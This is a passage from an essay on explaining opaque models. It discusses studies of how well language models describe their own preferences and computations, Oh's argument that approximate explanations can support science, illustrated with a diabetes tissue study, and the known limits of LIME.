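*The Quine Test* (2026) compares installed and native preferences more directly by testing whether a model's description of itself lets another model make the same choices on 110 questions. For preferences installed by an explicit policy, the description worked almost as well as the policy text, with a loss of 0.013. Descriptions of native preferences gave no reliable gain over a generic prompt, although a list of the model's actual answers did. The comparison doesn't show why, but one possibility is that a policy written in words is easy to put back into words, while native preferences may have no short verbal description.

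In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain computations that nobody had installed. They found that models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models could. But their reference explanations came from existing interpretability methods. If those methods are wrong about a network, a model trained on their explanations will learn to repeat the mistake.

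### Whether an approximate explanation can be enough

An explanation of an opaque model may be good enough for some purposes even if no test can show that it is fully correct. Oh defends this view for science. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, and Oh replies that scientists routinely learn from models they know to be simplified. An approximate explanation can give understanding if its users know where it departs from the truth and test what it suggests.

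Oh's main example is a study by Klein and co-authors, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Explanation methods highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances between islets and fat cells and found that they were shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

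The example is a good defence of using explanations to find hypotheses. The finding rests on the distances Klein measured, so it would stand even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. For the same reason, the example is not evidence that the explanation was correct. A refused loan applicant wants to know what the lender's model did, and a true fact about borrowers in general wouldn't answer that. The nearest equivalent to Klein's measurements is to change the feature named in the explanation and run the model again. The lender can do this, but the applicant usually can't.

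Oh also acknowledges that the argument includes no way to measure the limits within which an explanation holds. White-box checks can reveal some of these limits. For example, Garreau and von Luxburg showed with linear models that LIME can miss an important feature if its settings, such as the number of ranges, are poorly chosen. Someone who knows this can rerun LIME with a different number of ranges before concluding that a black box ignores a feature.
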